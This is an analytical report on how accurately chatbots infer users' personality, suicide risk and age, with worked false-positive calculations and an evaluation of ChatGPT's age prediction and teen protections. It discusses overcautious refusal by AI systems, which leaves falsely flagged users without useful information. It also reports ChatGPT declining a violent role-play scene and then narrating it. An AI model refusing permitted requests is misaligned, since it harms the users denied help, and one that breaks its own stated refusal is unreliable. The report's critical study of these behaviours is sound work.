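In a small pilot, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), people rated what AI systems produced about them. The systems sometimes left out interests or languages, which people had often mentioned outright, but never declined to describe someone's personality or values. The published percentages are consistent with only about 15 participants, too few to estimate accuracy reliably. But a system that always describes users' personalities will do so even for users who have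 revealed nothing about theirs.

### Histories that describe someone else

Even perfect reading of a history can give a false picture of the account holder, because much of what people type isn't about them.

| What the history contains | Example | Possible false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks | A nurse asks about overdoses every week | The user is at risk of suicide |
| Pasted text | A teacher pastes in pupils' essays for marking | The user is 14 |
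| Fiction | A novelist drafts a murderer's diary | The user is violent |
| Questions for someone else | A father asks about his daughter's eating | The user has an eating disorder |
| A shared account | A couple use one login | One person with both sets of problems |
| Selective use | Someone opens the chatbot only on bad nights | The user is always distressed |

None of the studies above measured how common these cases are. Zaman and Garimella come closest with an audit of 1.24 million messages, in which Llama found personal information in 34.5%. But they told Llama to assume that "Whatever the user asks about is about them" unless the user clearly indicated otherwise, so a question about chemotherapy would count as the user's own health information even if the patient was a neighbour. When the researchers checked 200 flagged messages by hand, they noted that a riddle written in the first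 person is not a disclosure.

ChatGPT's memory has also inferred a user's traits from a request. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study of the archives of 80 users. One of them had asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the user could have been choosing a present. A mistake about musical taste matters little, but the same kind of mistake would matter much more after a question about self-harm, which friends and parents also ask.

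Some of these problems fade as a history grows, since one pasted email has little influence on an average over hundreds of conversations. But a nurse's work brings up overdoses year after year, and someone who uses a chatbot only when miserable will never supply the cheerful conversations that would balance the average. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the averaged occasions are typical of the person's life. If they are not, a longer history makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

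Shared accounts also distort the research. The survey answers in the Rutgers study describe the person who donated the file. If a husband donated an account that his wife used more, a program that correctly inferred from her writing that the user was a woman would be marked wrong. This could explain some of the apparent errors about gender.

Researchers could fairly cheaply measure who wrote the text in chatbot histories and whom it concerned by asking donors to label 20 of their own conversations. With 500 donors, that would give 10,000 labelled conversations. Researchers could also use the labels to test whether a model can make these distinctions, which a safeguard needs to do before it records anything about the user.

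### People and measurements missing from the data

The youngest age bracket in the Rutgers study starts at 18, so its results do not measure how well a model would recognise a minor. Applying them to younger users would be risky, because a 15-year-old's homework questions may look much like a first-year student's. The sample also includes few older people. The donors came from Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and Zaman and Garimella describe them as younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. People with something to hide may also be less willing to sell their chat history to a university.

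Zaman and Hoque had real conversations but no clinical assessments to compare them with. Wang and colleagues knew each user's true level of distress, but only because a model played the user. To test whether real chat histories reveal depression, a study would need people who donate their chat histories and also complete a clinical interview or a good questionnaire.

A study of trait stability would need to assess users more than once. The Rutgers donors answered one survey, in February 2026, but their histories go back to when they opened their accounts. A donor who was 26 when surveyed could have written their first messages at 22 or 23. A model that read those messages and placed the donor in the 18–24 bracket would have been right about their age at the time, but the Rutgers study would count its answer as an error. This may partly explain why correct answers about age took so much history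 to settle.

The mismatch is worse for attributes that change faster than age. If users' histories cover two years but they fill in a depression questionnaire on only one day, a low correlation could mean that the model's estimates were wrong or that some users had recovered since writing the messages. Researchers could tell these apart by repeating the questionnaire every few weeks and comparing each result with the conversations from the same week.

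## What error rates mean for decisions about individual users

A safety system that infers an attribute has to act on it, perhaps by showing a helpline number, refusing a question or alerting a parent. Before choosing a response, a developer needs to know how many of the people it affects will lack the attribute. That number is hard to work out from a correlation or an accuracy figure alone, because it also depends on how common the attribute is.

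### Why most flags for a rare attribute are wrong

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. In a service with *N* users, *bN* have the attribute and the system flags *sbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* users do not have it, and the system flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first group of flags divided by both groups together, and *N* cancels out:

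PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a service has a million users, 0.15% of whom are planning suicide this week. Its system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 49,925 | 51,275 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 948,575 | 948,725 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is 1,350 / 51,275, or 2.6%, which means about 37 false flags for every correct one. The system also misses 150 people it should have flagged. It classifies 95% of all users correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would classify 99.85% correctly.

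Even finding everyone at risk (a sensitivity of 100%) would raise the PPV only to 2.9%. Reducing false positives would raise it much more, as the table shows for a sensitivity of 90%.

| Base rate | PPV if *f* is 5% | PPV if *f* is 1% | PPV if *f* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 2.6% | 12% | 57% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A flag multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*, the positive likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 90 / 5, or 18, so a flag is strong evidence, but because the odds start at about 1 to 666, it raises them only to about 1 to 37.

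Test sets can hide this problem. Nearly half of the requests in PSG-Agent's test called for refusal, and about 94% of its refusals were correct. If only 0.15% of requests called for refusal and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of its refusals would be correct.

### What the 0.15% counts

The base rate in the example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) uses OpenAI's data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. If they make up 0.15% of users, ChatGPT has roughly 670 million or more users a week, and a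 false positive rate of 5% would produce over 33 million false flags each week.

OpenAI counted conversations, so its figure leaves out people who are planning suicide but never mention it. It may also include novelists writing about a character who is planning suicide. Because the signs are so rare, small measurement errors matter a lot. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

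The figure also describes users' state during one week, so a developer shouldn't read it as the share who are "suicidal" in some lasting sense. Over a year, the share would still be 0.15% if the same people had such conversations every week, but 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if nobody had them in more than one week. The actual share must lie between these, and OpenAI's estimate doesn't show where.

Suppose 2% of users had such a conversation in the past year, and a system kept a perfect list of them. In any particular week, 0.15% of all users would be having one, which is only 7.5% of the people on the list. The list would be useful, since 7.5% is 50 times the rate among all users, but treating everyone on it as being in danger tonight would be wrong for more than nine out of ten of them.

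### From correlations to flags

Most research on reading personality from text reports correlations instead of sensitivities. To convert a correlation into a sensitivity, a developer has to decide who counts as having the trait and how many users to flag. Suppose "neurotic" means being in the top 10% on neuroticism, and the system flags the 10% of users with the highest text scores. If the text score and the trait follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, the correlation determines how much the two groups overlap.

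At a correlation of 0.3, about 22 of every 100 flagged users are really in the top 10%, and at 0.5 about 32 are. Flagging users at random would get 10. Because the number of flagged users equals the number in the top 10%, the system also misses 78% of the users in the top 10% at a correlation of 0.3 and 68% at 0.5.

The table includes Peters and colleagues' averages for the ordinary assistant (0.12) and the chatbot that assessed personality (0.44). The last column covers a rarer attribute, where the system looks for the top 1% of users and flags the 1% it scores highest.

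| Correlation | Of 100 users flagged as top 10%, number who are | Of 100 users flagged as top 1%, number who are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.44 | 29 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 32 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 47 | 27 |

Even at a correlation of 0.7, which is higher than almost any result for personality from text, more than half of the flags are wrong. At 0.3, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, far below the 18 in the suicide example. That example assumed a much more accurate system than the personality research justifies, although explicit talk of suicide should be easier to detect than a trait.

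Wrongly flagged users tend to score above average on the trait. At a correlation of 0.3, flagged users average about half a standard deviation above the mean, higher than roughly 70% of people. Many of the wrongly flagged users are therefore somewhat neurotic, but not extremely so. These errors matter little if the system only adopts a slightly gentler tone, and much more if it withholds information.

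The bell-curve assumption is weakest for the attributes that matter most to safety. On many symptom scales, most people score near zero and a few score very high. If those few write in unmistakable ways, a system might identify them better than the table suggests. It could also do worse, for example if severely depressed people write too little for the system to score. A developer who has real outcomes for a sample of users should count the correct flags directly instead of relying on the table.

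These figures are all averages over users, and the errors may fall much more heavily on some groups, as they did when Llama classified women who asked about Linux as men.

### Scoring the same user every week

A chatbot can score the same users repeatedly, so false positives accumulate. If the system in the suicide example runs every week with a false positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent from week to week, it will falsely flag about 93% of the users who were never at risk at least once in a year (1 − 0.95^52). A service that keeps every flag would then have a false one on file for each of those users.

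False positives are also easy to reduce when errors are independent. Suppose the system scores each user twice within a short period and acts only if it flags them both times. Sensitivity falls to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), but the false positive rate falls to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). The PPV rises from 2.6% to 33%, with 1,215 correct flags and about 2,500 false ones. Requiring three flags would raise the PPV to 90%, but the system would miss 407 of the 1,500 people planning suicide, compared with 150 when it requires only one flag.

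In practice, however, errors often persist, as with the nurse whose job keeps bringing up overdoses. If every false flag came from someone like that, the same 49,925 people would be flagged every time, so a second check would remove none of them. If half of the false flags came from such users and the other half were random, requiring two flags would raise the PPV only to about 4.5%. Requiring three would lower it to about 4.2%, because the third check would remove a larger share of the real cases than of the false ones.

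*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* shows how persistent flags can be. Its model predicts self-harm over the next 30 days among people in New South Wales who receive medication for opioid dependence. Each month it flagged about 5,160 of 28,000 people, and about 450 of those had not been flagged the month before. If each month's flags had been independent, about 4,200 would have been new. Some of this persistence must reflect lasting risk. But the model also uses hospital records from the previous 6 to 12 months, which barely change from one month to the next, so running it monthly provides much less information than 12 independent assessments a year would.

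Flags also become less accurate as users change, unless the service checks again. Suppose half of the people planning suicide in one week are no longer doing so a week later, and an equal number of others have started. If the service still relies on last week's flags, their PPV falls from 2.6% to 1.4% and their sensitivity from 90% to about 48%. Suicidal thoughts can change within hours, so a week may be far too long to keep a flag without checking again.

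### Fifty years of predicting suicide

Of the fields that bear on chatbots, psychiatry has studied this kind of prediction the longest. In 1983, Alex Pokorny published a study of 4,800 men admitted to a veterans' hospital in Houston. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) recounts that he used a wide range of rating scales to classify 803 of the men as high-risk. Over the next five years, 30 of those men died by suicide, so 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives. Of the 3,997 men he had classified as lower-risk, 37 also died by suicide.

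Three decades later, a US Army study used detailed personnel records and machine learning to predict suicides in the year after soldiers left psychiatric hospitals. This method was clearly better than Pokorny's at identifying a small group with much of the risk. Just over half of the suicides occurred in the 5% of cases with the highest scores, whereas Pokorny's high-risk group was 17% of his patients and included fewer than half of the suicides. Yet only 1.3% of the Army's high-risk group died by suicide, compared with 3.7% of Pokorny's, partly because the Army study followed people for one year instead of five.

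*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over that time. Few of the studies had tested several risk factors together, and the paper recommended machine-learning methods that could do this.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. Most had good overall accuracy, but in most of them the positive predictive value for death by suicide was 1% or less, meaning that at most 1 in 100 people flagged as at risk died by suicide. Both findings can be true because suicide is so rare.

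*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent meta-analysis of machine-learning models, covering 53 studies and 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of people, the models identified 45% of those who later died by suicide and 46% of those who were later hospitalised for self-harm, with a false positive rate of about 5% for both. The models therefore rated more than half of the people who came to harm as low-risk. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

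The models looked much better in studies that compared a chosen group of patients who harmed themselves with a chosen group who did not, with a sensitivity for self-harm of 82%. Spittal and colleagues explain that this design tends to exaggerate accuracy, and that the reported PPVs can be an artefact of choosing equal numbers of each kind of patient.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated what a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best they found, would mean in different groups:

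| Group and outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Base rates also fall as the prediction period gets shorter. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports that, among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, about 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days, but only 0.19% within seven days. A chatbot's decision about how to answer tonight requires a prediction for a much shorter period.

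A high PPV can likewise reflect a high base rate among the patients more than the accuracy of the method. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a model that combined health records with patients' own answers flagged two-thirds of the people who attempted suicide within a month, with a PPV of about 30%. The base rate was already so high that a flag only slightly more than doubled the probability of an attempt, whereas a flag in the example of a million users multiplies it by nearly 18, even though the PPV there is only 2.6%.

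Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) dispute the pessimistic reading in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, which reviews 167 models and 29 tests of models on new data. Their preferred measure is the C index, the chance that a randomly chosen person who came to harm had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The median C index in the tests on new data was 0.81, similar to that of models doctors use for heart disease. The reviewers single out five models that also gave roughly correct probabilities, and say that blanket criticism of the field is not based on evidence.

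The two reviews disagree more about how to use the numbers than about the numbers themselves. A model with a C index of 0.81 ranks patients quite well, but most of the people it ranks as highest risk will still not die by suicide. Whether the model is useful despite this depends on what a service does with the ranking. The evidence behind the favourable review is also weak, since the review rates the development of all 167 models as at high risk of bias, and only 14 had been tested on new data.

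### When acting is worth the false alarms

A developer can work out how likely an attribute has to be before a response does more good than harm. Let *p* be the probability that a user has the attribute. A false alarm, which means acting when the user doesn't have it, costs *F*. A miss, which means not acting when the user does, costs *M*. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

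*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. It sets the harm of an unneeded operation at 5, the harm of an undetected cancer at 95, and the harm of a cancer that doctors detect and treat at 15. Missing a cancer therefore does 95 − 15, or 80, more harm than treating it. The risk threshold for operating is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, so surgeons should accept up to 16 unneeded operations for each cancer they find.

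Subtracting the 15 is easy to forget, and it matters a great deal for suicide. *M* is less than the value of a life, because most people who talk about planning suicide would not have died that week, and no response saves everyone who would have. Setting *M* equal to the value of a life would wrongly justify almost any response to almost any flag. Suppose 1% of people who talk about planning suicide would otherwise have died that week, a police visit halves that risk, and a death is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded visit. Then *M* is 0.005 × 1,000, or 5 times *F*, and the threshold is 1 / 6, or 17%. The PPV of 2.6% is well below that.

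The rule requires a probability for each user, but the PPV is an average over all flagged users. Suppose 500 of the 51,275 flagged users wrote very explicit messages, and 90% of those 500 are planning suicide. Only about 1.8% of the remaining flagged users would be planning it. A response that makes sense for the first group could be badly wrong for the second, so Wynants and colleagues recommend keeping the estimated probability when there is time to use it, instead of reducing it to "high-risk" or "low-risk".

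The probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 suicide models. They also warn that a model trained on data adjusted to contain more cases will overestimate risk. If a model trained on equal numbers of suicidal and non-suicidal users gives someone a probability of 90%, the evidence raises the odds that the person is suicidal by a factor of 9. At a real base rate of 0.15%, the correct probability is about 1.3%.

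### Cheap responses and universal ones

The rule does not require a high PPV. Doctors routinely act on low probabilities. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* discusses guidelines based on a 3% risk threshold, which means accepting about 32 referrals of people without cancer for each person with it. The article argues that the threshold should vary with the harm of the tests and the benefit of treatment.

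Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, similarly argue that a low PPV in suicide prediction may not be a problem if being classified as high-risk does no harm and the response has other benefits. They cite a study of American primary care that worked out how accurate a model would have to be to justify its cost. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls needed a PPV of 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed 1.7% or 0.2%. These thresholds assume a false positive rate of 5%, as does the example of a million users, but that example predicts planning rather than attempts.

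Nielssen and colleagues reply that if a response is effective and harmless, there is no reason to deny it to the low-risk group, where many of the deaths occur. They would abandon risk categories and give every patient a good standard of care.

Which side is right depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The table shows the net benefit of three policies for the million users. Net benefit is the number of people correctly helped, minus one for every set of false alarms that together are as bad as one miss. Helping nobody scores zero.

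| False alarms as bad as one miss | Respond to flagged users | Respond to everyone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1,146 | −48,425 | Respond to nobody |
| 100 | 851 | −8,485 | Respond to flagged users |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 502 | Respond to flagged users |
| 10,000 | 1,345 | 1,400 | Respond to everyone |

Flagging is the best policy when a miss is between 37 and about 6,300 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the system causes more harm than it prevents. Above it, the response is so harmless compared with a miss that everyone should get it, which makes flagging unnecessary. Nielssen and colleagues write about psychiatric patients, whose base rate is much higher than that of chatbot users. A higher base rate makes it easier to justify helping everyone, so even if their conclusion is right for hospitals, it may not apply to chatbots.

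*Suicide prediction models* (2020) recommends judging prediction tools by their net benefit for a specific decision, not by sensitivity or PPV. It adds that calculating net benefit requires evidence about how well preventive responses work, and most of that evidence doesn't exist. Chatbot developers have the same problem, because they can count how often a helpline message appears, but to fill in *M* they would need to know how often the message changes what happens next.

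### Four responses to the same flag

The next table applies the threshold to different responses. The ratio for the police comes from the assumptions above, and the others are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Response | Harm if the flag is wrong | Cost of a miss, as a multiple of a false alarm | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | Brief annoyance | 1,000 | 0.1% |
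| Refuse an answer | The user goes without useful information | 20 | 5% |
| Alert a parent or other contact | A secret revealed, or conflict at home | 10 | 9% |
| Send the police | Fear, and possibly injury or detention | 5 | 17% |

On these figures, a flag with a PPV of 2.6% would justify only the helpline. Even that has a drawback, because users who get a helpline number whenever they sound tired may learn to skip it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel mention a similar "alarm fatigue" among clinicians who see too many false warnings.

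Refusal can cause harm that the developer never sees, which is why it can look like the cautious choice. Someone who asks how much of a painkiller is safe and gets no answer may guess or ask a less reliable source. All 49,925 falsely flagged people would face this risk if they asked such a question.

An alert to another person can't be undone. ChatGPT's optional Trusted Contact feature reduces the harm of a false alarm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. Adult users choose the contact themselves. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person, and trained staff then review the situation. IT Brief New Zealand reports that staff aim to finish the review within an hour and that the alert contains no transcript. Teenagers have less choice about who is alerted. Their parents already get notifications when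 a teen account shows signs of distress, according to mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions*, and for some teenagers a parent is the source of the distress.

Human review works like a second test. If reviewers also had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and their errors were unrelated to the system's, the PPV would rise from 2.6% to 33%, enough for any response in the table. But they would have to check 51,275 flags a week for every million users, and a conversation the system wrongly flagged might well mislead them too. A service with a small team would need a much stricter first test, which would miss more people.

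The expected-cost rule may not be enough when the police are involved. It lets a benefit to one person outweigh a harm to another, and Nielssen and colleagues reject that reasoning as a justification for coercion. They argue that a person's estimated suicide risk is never enough on its own to justify detaining or forcibly treating them. On that view, even with a higher PPV, whoever intervened would also need to show, for example, that the person could not make their own decisions about treatment.

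When a system relaxes safeguards, the dangerous error is instead to treat a vulnerable user as safe. In the example of a million users, 99.98% of those without a flag are not planning suicide. That figure is high mainly because planning suicide is rare, so it is a weaker reason to give these users fuller answers than it appears.

The relevant base rate is the proportion of at-risk users among people who make the particular request. Suppose 1,000 users ask what dose of a medicine would be fatal, and 100 of them are at risk. A system with the 45% sensitivity that Spittal and colleagues found for suicide, and a false positive rate of 5%, would leave 910 users unflagged, including 55 of those at risk. If it answered the unflagged users freely, about 6% of them would be at risk. If a harmful answer to an at-risk user is 100 times as bad as an overcautious answer to someone else, the service should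 relax its safeguards only when that share is below about 1%. The true share could also be higher than 6%, because a person determined to get the answer can falsely claim to be a pharmacist.

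## Age prediction in ChatGPT

Age should be one of the easier attributes for a chatbot to infer. Every user has a true age, which changes predictably and which a passport can verify. A system that only has to tell whether someone is under 18 also has just two possible answers. If it still makes many mistakes, a developer should expect at least as much trouble with an attribute such as impulsiveness.

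### How ChatGPT classifies an account

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as how long the account has existed, when it is usually active, how its use changes over time and the age the user gave. A later OpenAI help article, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user discusses. The prediction can override a stated date of birth.

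Each of these signals is weak evidence of age. For example, a teacher and a pupil both keep school hours and ask about homework. OpenAI does not explain how much weight the model gives each signal.

When the system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and encouragement of extreme dieting. According to the January announcement, OpenAI defaults to "a safer experience" when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. Most of the signals are tied to an account, so the system has few of them when someone uses ChatGPT without logging in. If OpenAI applies this default to logged-out users, they get the safer experience whatever their age.

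In August 2026, OpenAI combined its protections for minors into a product called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the product automatically includes anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It adds a tutoring mode, break reminders, and rules against romantic language and against implying that the chatbot has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says that teenagers cannot turn it off themselves.

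Predictions can change. Someone may use the adult version for months before a new prediction moves them into ChatGPT for Teens. They then get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Accounts also move from the teen version to the adult one when a verified date of birth shows that the user has turned 18 or when the system classifies them as an adult.

OpenAI is gradually automating this move to an adult account. Its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says the user and any linked parent will get about a week's notice before the teen protections and parental link end. If the system wrongly moves a 16-year-old, the parent cannot correct the mistake because only the teenager can verify their age, and a teenager who prefers the adult version has no reason to do so.

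### Appeals

Adults placed in the teen version can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or "an age prediction", which suggests that the selfie check is also an estimate, based on the user's face instead of their habits. A selfie check is unlikely to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old reliably, so an ID is much better evidence for users close to 18.

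Once Persona has confirmed a user's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults can also verify in advance to avoid being assessed at all, but this option isn't available for every account.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported soon after the January launch that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version. The article quotes users who objected more to the remedy than to the mistake. One wrote that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. If such users are misclassified, they may give up ChatGPT altogether rather than just lose some role play. TechRadar doesn't count the affected adults, so its report doesn't show how often these errors happen.

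Appeals also correct only one kind of error, because an adult in the teen version has a reason to complain and a 15-year-old in the adult version usually doesn't. ChatGPT does not show the "Verify age" option in the settings of accounts it treats as adult. If OpenAI judged the system by the number of appeals, it would learn about the adults it had wrongly flagged but almost nothing about the minors it had missed.

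### Reported error rates

OpenAI's announcements and help articles don't give the share of minors the system misses or the share of adults it wrongly flags. The only figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026 about a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the report found that the system had "at one point" classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives the same figure but qualifies it with "at times".

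If the denominator is all the minors tested, the system's sensitivity was 88%. Neither summary gives the test's date, the number of people tested or how OpenAI knew their true ages. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

Both articles apply the 12% to the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week, which would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. That number may be too high, because many minors give their real age when they sign up and go into the teen version without any prediction. However, minors who claim to be adults may be harder to detect than average, since stated age is one of the signals.

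The missing false positive rate matters just as much. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors, and a sensitivity of 88%. The table shows how the PPV depends on the false positive rate. The last column assumes that four in five minors gave their true age, which leaves 20 million for the system to find.

| False positive rate | Adults wrongly flagged | PPV if the system must find all minors | PPV if it must find only those who lied |
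|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% | 66% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% | 28% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% | 16% |

These are illustrations, not estimates of ChatGPT's performance. They show that a system could find 88% of minors and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Because OpenAI chooses the safer version in doubtful cases, ChatGPT would miss fewer minors but wrongly flag more adults.

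A system's miss rate can also vary widely with age, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a system's age estimates have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of three years, and it flags everyone whose estimated age is below 19½. If minors are spread evenly from 13 to 18, it misses about 12% of them overall, but 2% of those aged 13½ and 25% of those aged 17½. It also flags 63% of adults aged 18½ and 3% of those aged 25. Missing a 17-year-old is less worrying than missing a 13-year-old, because the protections matter more for the younger child. Developers who publish an error rate should therefore break it down by age.

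There is little to compare these figures with. TechRadar mentions that adults also complained about similar tools that YouTube and Instagram have tried, but it gives no accuracy figures. The Rutgers study of donated ChatGPT histories included nobody under 18.

### Accounts that posed as teenagers

The most detailed outside test appears in *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places.

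None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, and in some cases stated it correctly, but it did not apply protections or ask the testers to verify their age.

This result is hard to reconcile with a sensitivity of 88%. If the system caught 88% of such users within a week, and its errors were independent, it would miss three accounts in a row only about 0.2% of the time. The 88% may not apply to minors who register as adults, or the system may need more than a week, which would make sense for a model that looks at patterns of use over time. The testers may also have revealed that they were adults through habits they didn't think to disguise. The test therefore does not provide a general miss rate, but it shows that a child could spend a week in the adult version without hiding their age.

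The failure was in the system that sets the account's age category, which did not act on "I'm 13" even though the language model interpreted it correctly. One such sentence isn't proof, since users also paste in other people's words. But repeated statements, together with a week of middle-school homework, seem more than enough to justify asking the user to verify their age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues on behalf of the Institute that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before giving access.

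The Institute also warns that parents who see ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old may assume that the protections are on.

### Failures after the age is known

Most of the Institute's 4,000 prompts came from accounts registered to teenagers. ChatGPT did not have to predict the user's age on these accounts, so even perfect age prediction would not fix problems there.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It was less consistent about violence. In one case it declined to act out a scene in which someone threatens herself with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence.

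The Institute also checked whether ChatGPT pointed teenagers in trouble towards help. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The testers ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the August launch.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
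| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT offered no crisis resource in about a quarter of the cases that needed one, both before and after the launch. It also offered one for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one, according to the clinicians. The comparison over time is less certain, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The Institute also did not measure how closely its raters agreed.

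The parental alerts are harder to judge. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent, and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. In tests that ran for weeks, the Institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the topic.

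The Institute concludes that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious any one of them is. When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it said instead that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for less time than that, so they don't show what ChatGPT would detect. Others had been linked for longer and do support the Institute's criticism, but the Institute doesn't report how many there were. The accounts that produced alerts had both a longer history and an older link, so the tests can't separate the two explanations. Running the same conversations on accounts linked a week earlier but otherwise unused would separate them.

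In either case, a parent who links an account because they are worried tonight may wrongly believe that the alerts are already working.

ChatGPT also makes little use of a user's exact age, and all teenagers under 18 get the same version. The Institute found no meaningful difference in vocabulary, complexity or choice of topics between ChatGPT's replies to accounts registered as 13 and as 17.

### Attributes that nobody can verify

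Age prediction has advantages that most decisions based on user traits lack. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can prove their age with a passport. Someone wrongly labelled suicidal has no equivalent document, and their denial is weak evidence because people in danger also deny being suicidal. Proof of age also lasts, so OpenAI can permanently stop predicting that user's age. By contrast, a user's truthful report that they are fine doesn't show that they will still be fine a few days later.

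Developers can also measure errors about age much more easily than errors about impulsiveness. OpenAI could ask a random sample of users to verify their age, then count the adults misclassified as minors and the minors misclassified as adults, although minors posing as adults would probably be the most likely to refuse. A similar check on impulsiveness would compare the system's guess with the results of a questionnaire, which has errors of its own.

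Even with these advantages, the reported miss rate for age was about 12%. Personality scores would do far worse. At the correlation of 0.12 from chats with an assistant, a system that flagged a tenth of users as the most neurotic would miss about 86% of those who actually were. The gap is very wide, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI may flag a larger share of users to reach its 12%.

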